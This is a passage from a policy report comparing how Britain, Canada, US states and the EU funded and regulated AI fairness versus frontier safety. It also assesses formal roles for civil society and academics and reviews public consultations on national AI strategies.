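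Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, in effect claiming a division of labour. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme, and its work on AI assurance (audits and other ways of checking that a system is trustworthy).

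The grant scheme did useful work on a small scale. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes four projects that shared just over £465,000. In one, the company Coefficient Systems asked nine large language models to rank CVs that were nearly identical except for the applicant's name. One model favoured women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job. Another team, at King's College London, studied a model for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital patients. The model performed worse for people with short medical records, including younger patients and emergency admissions, so the team redesigned it and got more consistent results.

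The CV test resembles a safety institute's work because it involves putting carefully varied questions to large language models and measuring the answers. Institute staff with early access to a new model could run the test before any employer used the model for hiring. But the projects also raised questions that model testers can't settle, such as which definition of fairness an organisation should adopt and whether correcting for bias would break equality law. Kyle had a reasonable case for giving those questions to another body.

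His case was weaker than it looked because one of his two examples, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, ended in March 2025, within five weeks of his letter. Only the other, AI assurance, continued after that.

### What the British figures can show

DSIT (2025) put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26, about 142 times the £465,000 that the Fairness Innovation Challenge gave out in total.

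This ratio is a poor estimate of how Britain divides its money between frontier safety and fairness, because the £465,000 covers only one grant scheme. It excludes the budgets of the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, though both deal with biased AI. It also excludes university research grants and the assurance programme. If all of these together spent £5 million a year on bias in AI, the ratio would fall to about 12 to 1. Nobody has published the real figure, partly because a regulator that investigates a biased hiring tool doesn't necessarily record the cost as AI work.

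The comparison also sets one year of the institute against the whole life of the grant scheme, which makes the gap look smaller than it was. Weapons tests need scarce specialists and secure facilities, while the four fairness projects cost about £116,000 each on average, so even a government that valued the two equally would probably spend more on the weapons tests.

After the institute dropped bias from its work, DSIT planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, a cut of 9% before inflation. DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations, but it calls its figures a guide, so they may change. The four-year total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the research spending in the same plan. The institute's budget does not show whether money for fairness went elsewhere.

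British ministers therefore redefined risk as critics had feared, but nobody has shown that they moved money or staff from fairness to frontier safety. The new team's remit covers present harms, including fraud and child sexual abuse, as well as future ones. Crime and national security displaced bias as much as fears about losing control of AI did.

### Canada's promises

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026) is a good test of whether equity promises come with money, because the government attached sums and dates to many of its plans. The government accepts that there is "considerable evidence" that AI harms some groups, including Indigenous Peoples, more than others. It promises to update laws to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias and commits to Gender-Based Analysis Plus, a federal method for checking how a policy affects people of different sexes,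 ethnic backgrounds, ages and abilities.

| Promise | Sum given (Canadian dollars) | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Laws to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias | None | None |
| Gender-Based Analysis Plus across AI policy | None | None |
| Promotion of a national standard on accessible and equitable AI | None | None |
| Government AI that works equally well in English and French | None | None |
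| Free digital skills training, with emphasis on underrepresented groups | $30 million | None |
| Expansion of the Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | None |
| Affordable computing power for smaller companies | $700 million | None |
| AI use by 60% of businesses, up from 12% | $500 million for regional programmes, among others | 2034 |

The training scheme is the only equity promise in the table with its own funding. It may help a teenager from a poor district find a job in AI, but it does not help a loan applicant whom a lender's software unfairly rejects. The promise about bias laws is vaguer. It appears in the introduction to a list of planned actions on privacy, online safety and elections, none of which mentions bias.

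The pledge on English and French is the easiest to enforce, even without a budget, because an auditor could put the same 1,000 questions to a government chatbot in both languages and compare the errors. Canada's language laws give French speakers a strong claim to equal service, which may be why ministers were so definite here. They were less definite about racialised communities and people with disabilities, promising to address "systemic barriers" without naming a testable result.

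The safety institute received more money than fairness, but growth received far more than either. Four of the largest items for companies are $700 million for computing power, $500 million for regional programmes, a $500 million growth fund and $500 million in finance for smaller firms. These total $2.2 billion, or 44 times the institute's $50 million. Some of that is finance or investment that the state may get back, so the true cost may be lower. Even so, shifting all the institute's new money to fairness would still leave fairness with far less than growth. The government is also giving artists and other creators $50 million, the same amount as the institute, to use AI on their own terms.

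Within days, Canada's National Union of Public and General Employees criticised the strategy in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026). The union objected that ministers had promised laws without saying what the laws would contain or when they would be introduced. It also pointed out that ministers wanted workers to help shape the use of AI but proposed nothing to strengthen unions or to stop employers using AI to spy on staff. The union is right that the dates are missing. Its further demand, public ownership of AI systems and data centres that handle sensitive information, is more contentious because it would add costs that the strategy leaves largely to private investors.

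The government introduced part of the legislation on 15 June as Bill C-36, its third attempt to reform privacy law for companies, according to the law firm Miller Thomson. Another firm, Gowling WLG, reports that the bill recognises privacy as a fundamental right, sets up a new regulator and allows penalties of up to $25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for certain offences. Companies would also have to explain automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person.

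WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* explains that Bill C-27 of 2022 included a separate AI act, which would have required companies with high-impact systems to assess risks and take steps against bias. Bill C-27 failed, and the government left those duties out of its successor, Bill C-36.

A right to an explanation is a poor substitute for a duty to check for bias. Suppose a lender's software approves 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women with similar finances. Each of the 800 rejected women could ask for an explanation and might receive an accurate one, such as a short credit history, without learning that the software approved men at one and a half times the rate. Only someone with all 2,000 results could see that, and the duty to explain decisions doesn't require the lender to check. Canadian human rights law still forbids the discrimination,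 but an applicant who wants to rely on that law needs evidence that an individual explanation will rarely provide.

### State laws in the United States

American states have done more than Congress to regulate AI, and their laws on frontier safety have fared better than the most ambitious law on bias. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to a few large developers. Colorado's 2024 bias law, SB 24-205, applied to companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, house or lend to.

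| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
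| Colorado SB 24-205 | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination; assess the system's impact | Discrimination duties removed in May 2026 |

Colorado's legislators had already postponed their law from February to June 2026 after businesses complained. In the spring, xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, challenged it in federal court, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case, according to Prakash Jaganathan's *Daily Briefing* (2026). By mid-May the state had removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination before they took effect, leaving rules that rely mainly on notice, as Jaganathan's *AI Governance & Ethics Briefing* (2026) reports. A rejected tenant may now learn that software played a part in the decision, but this law no longer specifically requires the landlord to make sure the software is fair.

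Other American states still have rules on biased AI after Colorado's retreat. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. California adopted rules in 2025 that apply its employment discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Texas's AI law instead bans systems that someone builds or uses with the intent to discriminate, and an unequal effect alone is not enough to prove intent. The hiring tool that shortlisted 300 men and 200 women could therefore break the law in Illinois but be legal under the Texas AI act.

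The frontier laws also have gaps. Developers in California write their own safety frameworks, which the state mostly just requires them to publish and follow. Only Illinois will require the largest developers to pay an outsider to check their compliance, starting in 2028. A short reporting deadline would still help in a case like the Medicare breach, but a state can define a "critical" incident so narrowly that a break-in with little damage doesn't qualify.

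### The European Union's uneven timetable

The EU covers both subjects in one law, the AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems for hiring, credit, benefits and policing must, among other requirements, check training data for bias and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Some organisations that use such systems, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights.

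The duties for frontier models took effect first, in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on 7 May to postpone them until December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and benefits, according to Jaganathan's summary of an analysis by the law firm Covington. Just before the deal, AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026) reported that negotiators were discussing a delay until August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Suppliers of hiring software therefore have to check their training data 28 months after the same Act began requiring frontier developers to assess whether their models could help with a biological weapon.

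The delay covers all the high-risk duties, including those on accuracy and cybersecurity, rather than singling out fairness. One official reason was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. In the same deal, negotiators added bans on AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse, both of which are present harms. The first parts of the Act to apply, in February 2025, also dealt with present harms, including social scoring and most uses of emotion recognition at work. European discrimination and data protection law continues to apply in the meantime.

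The code of practice for general-purpose models is better evidence for the critics. Companies that sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The first draft, of November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final version, of July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, so they may still identify discrimination as one. But the code requires a company to do little about discrimination unless the company itself concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of it.

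That choice can be defended, because whether a model discriminates depends heavily on how an employer or a bank uses it, and the high-risk rules are meant to address discrimination at that stage. This division made sense while the high-risk rules were about to take effect. Now that they have been delayed, companies can leave discrimination out of one set of duties because a second set covers it, even though the second set does not yet apply.

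### Why frontier rules have fared better

California and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws and also have rules on bias, which counts against the claim that frontier safety displaced fairness in lawmaking. In Colorado, the pressure came from a company and the federal government, which objected to the discrimination duties themselves and were not trying to make room for a frontier law. The displacement claim fits the European code of practice better, because its drafters chose which risks to name and dropped discrimination from the final list. But they may have done so more because discrimination is hard to measure in a model with thousands of uses than because they thought it mattered less.

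Industry lobbying explains more of what happened in Colorado, and it fits the suspicion that companies prefer rules about future disasters to liability for current products. xAI, which builds frontier models, went to court over a law on bias, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But much of the industry also fought SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier bill, so companies do not simply accept safety rules and reject bias rules.

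The number of firms affected probably matters too. Suppose a frontier law costs each of 10 developers $2 million a year, and a bias law costs each of 20,000 employers, lenders and landlords $5,000. The bias law costs five times as much in total, although each developer pays 400 times as much as each business covered by the bias law. More importantly, every legislator has some of those businesses in their district, and most have no frontier developer. Colorado tried to limit this problem by excusing firms with fewer than 50 employees from some of the duties, but thousands of others still had a reason to complain.

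However, SB 1047 would also have applied to only a few developers, and it failed. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care. SB 53, which replaced it, does neither and mainly requires developers to publish and report. Colorado's law originally imposed a duty of reasonable care too, but what remains is mainly a duty to give notice. New York City's rule on bias audits for hiring tools, which has survived since 2023, also relies on publishing results. On both safety and bias, legislators have found it easier to make companies disclose what they do than to make them liable for harm.

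This explanation fits the American cases better than displacement does, though Illinois's audits go beyond disclosure and its employment law imposes liability for discriminatory effects. Lawmakers could test it with a bias law that requires only the largest suppliers of hiring software to publish selection rates for men and women. If that law passed as easily as SB 53, Colorado's mistake was imposing duties that were too broad and heavy. The subject of bias itself would be the more likely obstacle if the narrower law also failed.

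## Arguments for and against giving civil society and academics a formal role

Many campaigners and researchers want governments to give civil society and academics a formal role in writing AI strategies and rules, because businesses are better placed to lobby than the people AI harms. Businesses in Colorado told legislators what the state's bias law would cost them, whereas people rejected by biased software often don't know that software was involved, and few have lobbyists. Advocates also argue that affected people know about harms developers don't see, that independent academics can check companies' claims, that including more groups makes regulatory capture harder, and that people subject to decisions have a claim to be heard. They tend not to distinguish between these arguments, although the arguments support quite different arrangements.

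### What affected people know

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted a model that scored childcare benefit applications for risk and gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that officials who used the model could not see why an applicant had scored highly. Parents lost their benefits over errors as small as a missing signature, and the authority refused to tell them what was wrong. A mother wrongly accused of fraud knew she was innocent years before ministers accepted it, but she had no way of knowing that a model had counted her nationality against her.

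It took several groups to establish what had happened. The National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families in August 2017, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), but officials treated them as an isolated case. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw brought the affair to wide attention in 2018 (DutchNews' *Renske Leijten*, 2020). The data protection regulator then investigated the use of nationality, and Amnesty used its findings and parliamentary papers to work out the model's role.

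Amnesty later examined Danish welfare software, including a model that used nationality to look for people who had moved abroad while claiming benefits. It found that 90% of the cases opened because of this model involved no fraud, Fortune (2024) reported. This gave the authorities something specific to answer, though it doesn't prove discrimination, since random checks might have found even less fraud.

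People affected by a system are therefore most useful once it is in use, when they can report what it does to them. Officials need a way to receive those reports and an investigator with access to the files. A seat on a council that helps write a strategy every few years provides neither, although a member who knows the Dutch case could insist that the strategy fund both.

### Checking what companies claim

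In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested software that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than its developer had reported. The researchers could test it because their own hospital used it and held the patients' records.

Academics rarely have the access they need to test a technology company's products. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that these companies are particularly hard to study because they restrict the data researchers need. A professor on an advisory board can tell ministers that nobody has tested a company's claim, but cannot test it without the model or the data. The argument from independence therefore mainly supports a legal right of access and the funding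 to use it.

### Making capture harder

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI companies influence American policy. It draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, held in early 2024. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes good rules that companies lobbied heavily for and bad rules that officials came up with themselves.

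The experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence through academia in 10. A company can set the agenda by, for example, running a workshop for officials on which AI risks matter most. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A British expert added that such a debate shuts out groups with a stake in what is really a political question. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about the classic danger of large firms using strict rules to keep out rivals.

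Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the first three AI summits. They found 249 examples of 27 patterns of capture, and the most common kind was a narrative such as "regulation stifles innovation". An executive who says this has only tried to influence policy, by Wei and colleagues' definition. The count shows how often journalists reported such attempts, but it is little evidence of how often they worked.

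*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 public comments that US agencies received on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Officials who heard only from companies would have seen much less published evidence.

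The result also casts some doubt on the claim that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, which came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' interviews. But companies have other ways to reach officials, and their trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as the companies themselves. Tran and colleagues counted citations without judging how commenters used them. They also left out comments shorter than two pages, including more than 8,000 from individuals, so a parent's one-page account of a wrongful refusal would not appear in their data.

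If agenda-setting is the main danger, when civil society and academics get involved matters more than how many seats they hold. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before officials draft a law may be the most important, because it sets the framing. Critics who first see a strategy as a finished draft can suggest corrections to the text, but only after others have chosen which subjects it covers.

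### The claim to be heard

The Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that for years, parents "never had a chance". It blamed legislators and the courts as well as the tax authority. Better information would have helped those parents, but they also had a claim to be heard before officials took their money, even if the officials had already known everything they would say.

That claim belongs to the people a decision affects, and it does not automatically pass to a professor or a charity's policy officer. In individual cases, it supports giving those people reasons, a hearing and an appeal. Philosophers disagree about how far it applies to general policy, but if it applies to a national strategy, it favours representatives whom affected people can choose and remove. Union members, for example, can vote out their leaders, but benefit claimants cannot remove the leaders of a think tank that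 writes about benefits.

### Conflicts of interest on every side

Academics may depend on the companies they are supposed to check. Few universities own enough computing power to study large models, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that researchers who borrow it may end up doing work useful to the lender. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They cite a former Google policy employee who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy.

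Academics also do not always disclose their ties to industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a prominent academic proposal for evidence-based AI policy in which five of the 17 authors did not disclose their ties to companies. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies.

Company funding can change the balance of published research without changing any academic's views. Suppose 50 academics support a strict rule, 50 oppose it, and each publishes two papers a year. If a company funds 25 of the opponents and they double their output, 60% of the papers will oppose the rule, though every author is sincere. Declarations of interests would reveal the grants but would not restore the balance. Governments would have to pay for independent research and computing power to do that.

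Charities also have funders. Amnesty says it gets most of its money from members and individual donors, but many smaller groups rely on a few foundations, whether they work on present harms or on frontier safety, where Open Philanthropy has been a dominant funder. If a minister fills four civil society seats with organisations that share a funder, all four may give her the same view. Wei and colleagues' work was funded by gifts from supporters of RAND, an American research organisation, and they did not name the donors. They also concede that interests outside industry can influence policy, but they did not study this.

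Civil society groups and academics do not always bring evidence from outside their own organisations. Tran and colleagues found that 38 of 779 commenters accounted for 55% of the citations that commenters made to their own organisations' work. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups, nine were universities, ten were businesses and six were trade associations or coalitions.

A charity may have different priorities from the people it speaks for, even if its funding raises no concerns. Amnesty asked the Dutch government to compensate parents, but its report concentrated on the risk model, which it called a small part of the scandal. A family that owed tens of thousands of euros might reasonably have cared more about the debt than about a ban on self-learning algorithms. Ministers should therefore ask applicants for a seat who pays them and who can remove them. They should also not treat academics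 and affected people as substitutes for each other.

### Delay, secrecy, expertise and decoration

Wei and colleagues accept that consultation can slow policy in a fast-moving field. The EU's experience suggests that policy may also go ahead without the participants. The AI Act created an Advisory Forum to bring in civil society, academics and companies. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that the Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members. It appointed them in June 2026, too late for the forum to take part in the negotiations that postponed the rules on hiring and benefits software. A standing forum set up before drafting began could have commented by a fixed deadline without delaying the process.

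The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, but it applies to less of the work than officials may suggest. A union representative can ask why a safety institute no longer tests for bias without seeing instructions for making a nerve agent. Governments can usually publish remits, budgets and priorities. Where members need secret results, a government can give a few of them security clearance, but those members can't tell the people they represent what they learn.

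Officials may also say that campaigners lack technical knowledge. This objection is decisive for some questions, such as whether a model can hide its abilities during a test. But engineering knowledge cannot settle how many families a welfare office may wrongly refuse in order to catch one more fraudster. The Dutch officials did not understand their own model either. When a lay member needs technical help, the government can pay for an adviser.

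Campaigners themselves object that their inclusion may be merely symbolic. A minister can invite critics, ignore them and then cite their presence as proof of balance. ECNL, a European organisation that promotes civil society's rights and has a staff member on the forum, wonders whether the Commission will treat the forum as a "box-ticking" exercise. Governments can also easily end advisory bodies. Britain's AI Council, founded in 2019, wound down when its members' terms expired, and the government promised a "wider group of expertise" instead (Carter, *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council*). Before joining, members can protect themselves a little by insisting on the right to publish their advice and dissent.

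### What each design lets a participant change

| Design | What a participant can change | What the government still controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory seat | What officials hear | Whether to act on it | EU Advisory Forum |
| Voting seat | The body's decision, with enough allies | What the decision sets in motion | EU scientific panel |
| Funded participation | Who can afford to attend and prepare | The agenda and the outcome | Consumer representation in EU standard-setting |
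| Duty to respond in writing | The public record, and sometimes the grounds for a lawsuit | The outcome, if officials give adequate reasons | US federal rule-making |

An advisory seat can be worth having if decision-makers listen. The British government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which advises on AI in public services, first met in March 2026. Its chair is Jeni Tennison, according to the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026). Tennison runs Connected by Data, which helped organise the open letter against the Bletchley summit. Because ministers attend the panel's meetings, she can now question the government in person, but she can't stop a project.

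The EU's forum is bigger and further removed from decisions. The Commission must consult it on requests for technical standards, but otherwise it gives opinions when the Commission or a board of national governments asks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). Only 36 of its 174 members represent registered non-profits. The forum had not yet settled its voting rules in July, but under a simple majority those 36 would need votes from 52 other members to pass anything.

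The scientific panel, the EU's other advisory body under the Act, consists of 60 independent experts. A majority of them can issue a formal alert that a general-purpose model poses a risk across the EU (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). The Commission may then investigate but does not have to. The rights groups on the forum have no comparable power to issue alerts about biased hiring software.

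Funding affects who takes part in standard-setting. A large company can send a full-time specialist to every committee meeting, while a small charity may have to take its only policy officer off other work. The EU already funds much of the work of ANEC, an association that represents consumers in European standard-setting. Public money makes groups dependent on the government that provides it, but the government can reduce this dependence by fixing grants for several years and letting an independent body award them.

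American agencies must consider public comments before they issue a binding rule, and they usually explain their answers to the important ones. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. The binding text did not change in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court, but a written reason also gives critics something to challenge. A national AI strategy is not a binding rule, so a government would have to accept a similar duty voluntarily or legislate for it.

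### Britain's AI assurance consortium

In June 2026 the British government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to help turn AI auditing into a recognised profession. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium and lists eight founding members: BCS itself; four standards, measurement and quality bodies; the Ada Lovelace Institute; the computer scientist Wendy Hall; and one other independent expert. The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only founding organisation that specialises in AI's effects on society. No founding member is a union or a group of people affected by AI decisions.

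The industry has its own advisory group outside this core, led by the trade body techUK. This gives the core members some distance from the companies whose systems auditors will check. The separation is incomplete, because techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls for industry's insight to be embedded in every part of the work. The government also expects the consortium to help expand the audit market, and auditors would profit from that growth whether or not their audits protected anyone. The government thinks the market could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035.

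Members of the consortium can shape a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and guidance on what information auditors need. The guidance may matter most for bias, because average results can hide it. The Ada Lovelace Institute could push for the guidance to list results for each group among the information auditors need. But the consortium writes no binding rules, so a company could still refuse to provide those results or never commission an audit. The consortium has an initial term of one year.

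This design suits the argument from independence because it brings in people who know how to check a system and may help them get the information they need. It does much less for people in the position of the Dutch parents. An auditor might have found the nationality setting in the risk model if the tax authority had hired one and handed over the files. The parliamentary committee found that ministries repeatedly gave even parliament incomplete, inaccurate or late information. A seat, a vote or a right to a written answer would have helped the parents little unless someone could compel the authority to produce its records.

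## How governments have consulted on AI strategy and what changed

Few governments give outsiders a vote on an AI strategy or promise to answer their advice. Most of those that ask for outside views hold a public consultation, in which officials publish questions or a draft, collect comments for a few weeks and then decide the final text themselves. How much influence people have depends on who takes part, what officials ask, who summarises the answers and whether the text changes. Changes to the text are the hardest to check, because if a government never published a draft, nobody can compare versions to test its claim that it listened.

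### How few governments show that comments mattered

In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined whether governments had involved the public in writing their AI strategies. They started with 68 countries and the EU, a sample chosen for its mix of regions and incomes but not representative of the whole world. They counted only strategies contained in a single authoritative document, so they left out Colombia, which had several. Where a government had consulted the public, they assessed the process against 14 indicators, such as whether people could comment offline and whether the government explained what it did with the comments. They relied mostly on public documents and also contacted the officials responsible.

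| Position in October 2022 | Number |
|---|---|
| Countries in the sample, plus the EU | 69 |
| Had an AI strategy | 43 |
| Tried to involve the public in it | 18 |
| Openly invited anyone to comment | 13 |
| Gave evidence that comments had shaped the text | 4 |

The four governments were Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay. In Uruguay, an official replied to each comment on the consultation website. Germany's place in this group is doubtful because its government heard only from organisations and did not explicitly say how it had used their comments. Aaronson and Zable counted it because its strategy summarised and explained the comments at length. Without Germany, three of the 43 governments showed that the public had changed something.

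India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru invited comments only after releasing their strategies, too late for the comments to matter. Consultations lasted about a month on average, and some only two weeks. Turnout was usually tiny, with 28 comments in Uruguay, 46 in the United States, 51 in Norway and 413 in the United Kingdom. In Ireland, one of the few countries that reported the figure, members of the general public made up 14% of respondents. Aaronson and Zable could not tell whether other people lacked interest or had never heard of the consultations, since most governments only posted a notice on a website.

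A strategy can change after a consultation even if the people affected by AI had no influence on it. In 2019 the US government revised its AI research strategy to include a section on working with the private sector, and credited the comments it had received. About two thirds of the 46 commenters were businesses, business groups or professional associations, so the change probably suited most of them.

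Public comments may have influenced a strategy even when there is no evidence that they did, because officials can adopt a good suggestion without saying so. Officials can also credit the public with a change they already wanted. But when a government explains its changes, others can at least check the explanation.

### Chile's regional meetings

Aaronson and Zable also placed each country on a five-level scale of public participation: informing people, consulting them, involving them, collaborating with them and letting them decide. Seven of the 18 governments fell below the first level because they did not properly inform people before finalizing their strategies. Only Chile got as far as involving people, and no country went further.

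Chilean officials began with a small group of experts and then published a preliminary index of topics, so people could say what was missing before anyone had written the full text. They held webinars and regional round tables, and people organised their own workshops around the country. The pandemic forced all but the first two round tables online. Officials then held a formal consultation on a draft, with 209 participants, about 86% of them individuals. In a report on the results, they explained how they had reworded some objectives and added others, including one to promote the regulation of personal data.

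That new objective was modest. Chile's congress had been considering a data protection bill since 2017, so the consultation may have added support for the bill but did not start it. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, was more critical of the process than Aaronson and Zable. In 2022 it reviewed consultations in Chile, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay and found that officials had asked for public input late and had done too little to include women, remote communities, people with disabilities and people without internet access. Chile's consultation can deserve this criticism and still be the best of the 18 cases, because the others were weak.

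### Four later consultations

In February 2025 the White House asked the public which policies belonged in its AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 comments in just over five weeks, compared with 46 for the 2019 research strategy. But President Trump had already made American dominance in AI the aim in an order the month before. OpenAI asked the government to speed up data centre construction, promote exports of American AI and shield developers from state laws. The final plan included the first two, and it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. The administration already favoured most of these policies, so the overlap may not reflect OpenAI's influence.

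Copyright is a better test, because commenters disagreed about it. OpenAI and Google wanted freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and many writers and artists objected. The White House left the subject out of the plan, but at the launch Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. Officials published the comments but did not explain in the plan which recommendations came from the comments.

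Britain's consultation on AI and copyright is the clearest case of a government changing course, though it was narrower than a national strategy. From December 2024 to February 2025, the government asked people to choose between several options and stated its own preference, which was to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. It received more than 11,500 responses. Among people who answered the online survey, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3% backed the government's preferred option. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had one.

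The survey alone probably didn't achieve this. Famous musicians campaigned against the plan, newspapers printed their message on the front page, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to force the government to act. Musicians and publishers have trade bodies, lawyers and access to the press, which people wrongly refused a benefit usually lack. They also had a definite proposal to oppose, because ministers had published their preferred option. Officials counted the answers to each option, so everyone could see how little support the ministers' choice had and, later, that ministers had dropped it. Ministers had still not replaced it with a new law.

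South Africa's consultation collapsed because the draft national AI policy's reference list included works that did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft in April 2026, about two weeks after publishing it for comment. He thought the most likely explanation was that somebody had used AI to produce the references and nobody had checked them. The cabinet had already approved the draft for publication. Within days, outsiders found errors that officials had missed, which is a good argument for publishing drafts, but the episode does not show whether the government would have listened to comments on the policy.

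Public bodies in Northern Ireland screen new policies for their effects on groups such as children, disabled people and ethnic minorities, and carry out a full equality impact assessment if the effects could be serious. Officials decided that the draft AI strategy of 2026 did not need a full assessment. The Children's Law Centre, a charity, objected in *Northern Ireland's AI Strategy Response* (2026), noting that the consultation document did not refer to children and mentioned human rights only twice.

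The Children's Law Centre accepts that the strategy is high-level, and officials could argue that there is little to assess yet because it doesn't put any particular system into use. But the Centre objects that the government treats wide adoption of AI as inevitable, and if ministers settle that question now, a later assessment of one classroom tool can't reopen it. The Centre also argues that enthusiasm for AI distracts politicians from cuts to schools and mental health services.

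| Case | Who took part | What officials asked | Who summarised the answers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 2021 policy | 209 in the formal consultation, others in meetings | Comments on an index of topics, then a draft | Officials, in a results report | New and reworded objectives |
| US Action Plan, 2025 | More than 10,000 commenters | Priorities for a plan with a fixed aim | Officials published the comments themselves | Nothing that can be traced to comments |
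| UK copyright, 2024–26 | More than 11,500 respondents | A choice of options, one of them preferred | Officials, with a count for each option | Ministers dropped their preference |
| South Africa, 2026 | Few, before the withdrawal | Comments on a full draft | Nobody | The minister withdrew the draft over false references |
| Northern Ireland, 2026 | Charities among others | Comments on a draft with eight principles | No published summary by October | Too early to tell |

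### Canada's 30-day sprint

Canada's consultation attracted as much interest as the American and British ones, and the government published enough afterwards for outsiders to check its account of the results. In September 2025 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a "national sprint" to prepare a new strategy. The public could comment from 1 to 31 October. His department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), reports the results in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). More than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions, the largest response in the department's history. On average, respondents answered fewer than six questions each.

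About 83% of respondents answered as individuals. The 1,860 who named a sector were mostly professionals, and 35% of them worked in technology. Of the 3,146 who gave their age, 5% were 65 or older, compared with nearly a fifth of Canadians. The sector and age figures come from a minority of respondents and may not describe the rest, but they give no reason to treat the respondents as representative of Canadians.

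The choice of questions favoured growth. Seven of the 26 were about commercialising AI and building up Canadian companies, including one about what would help "our champions own the podium". Three were about safety and public trust. Only one question mentioned bias, and it asked how to make Canadians more aware of it rather than how to prevent it. None asked which uses of AI Canada should rule out. A respondent whose loan application had been unfairly rejected by software would have had to work out that the problem belonged under "public trust".

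Solomon also appointed an expert task force, whose members were to consult their own networks and write recommendations. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists 28 people, about half of them from companies or business groups. Seven members worked on commercialisation and investment, and four on safety and trust. The only union researcher and the head of the First Nations Technology Council both worked on education and skills.

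The first version of Canada's task force had no Black members, law professor Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. The government hurriedly added a Black law student after a large group of Black academics protested to the prime minister. Scassa also argues that a short deadline favours people with time and resources over small charities and people with full workloads. The task force itself struggled with the timetable, and its reports did not appear until February 2026, but the government gave the public no extra time.

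### The boycott and the People's Consultation

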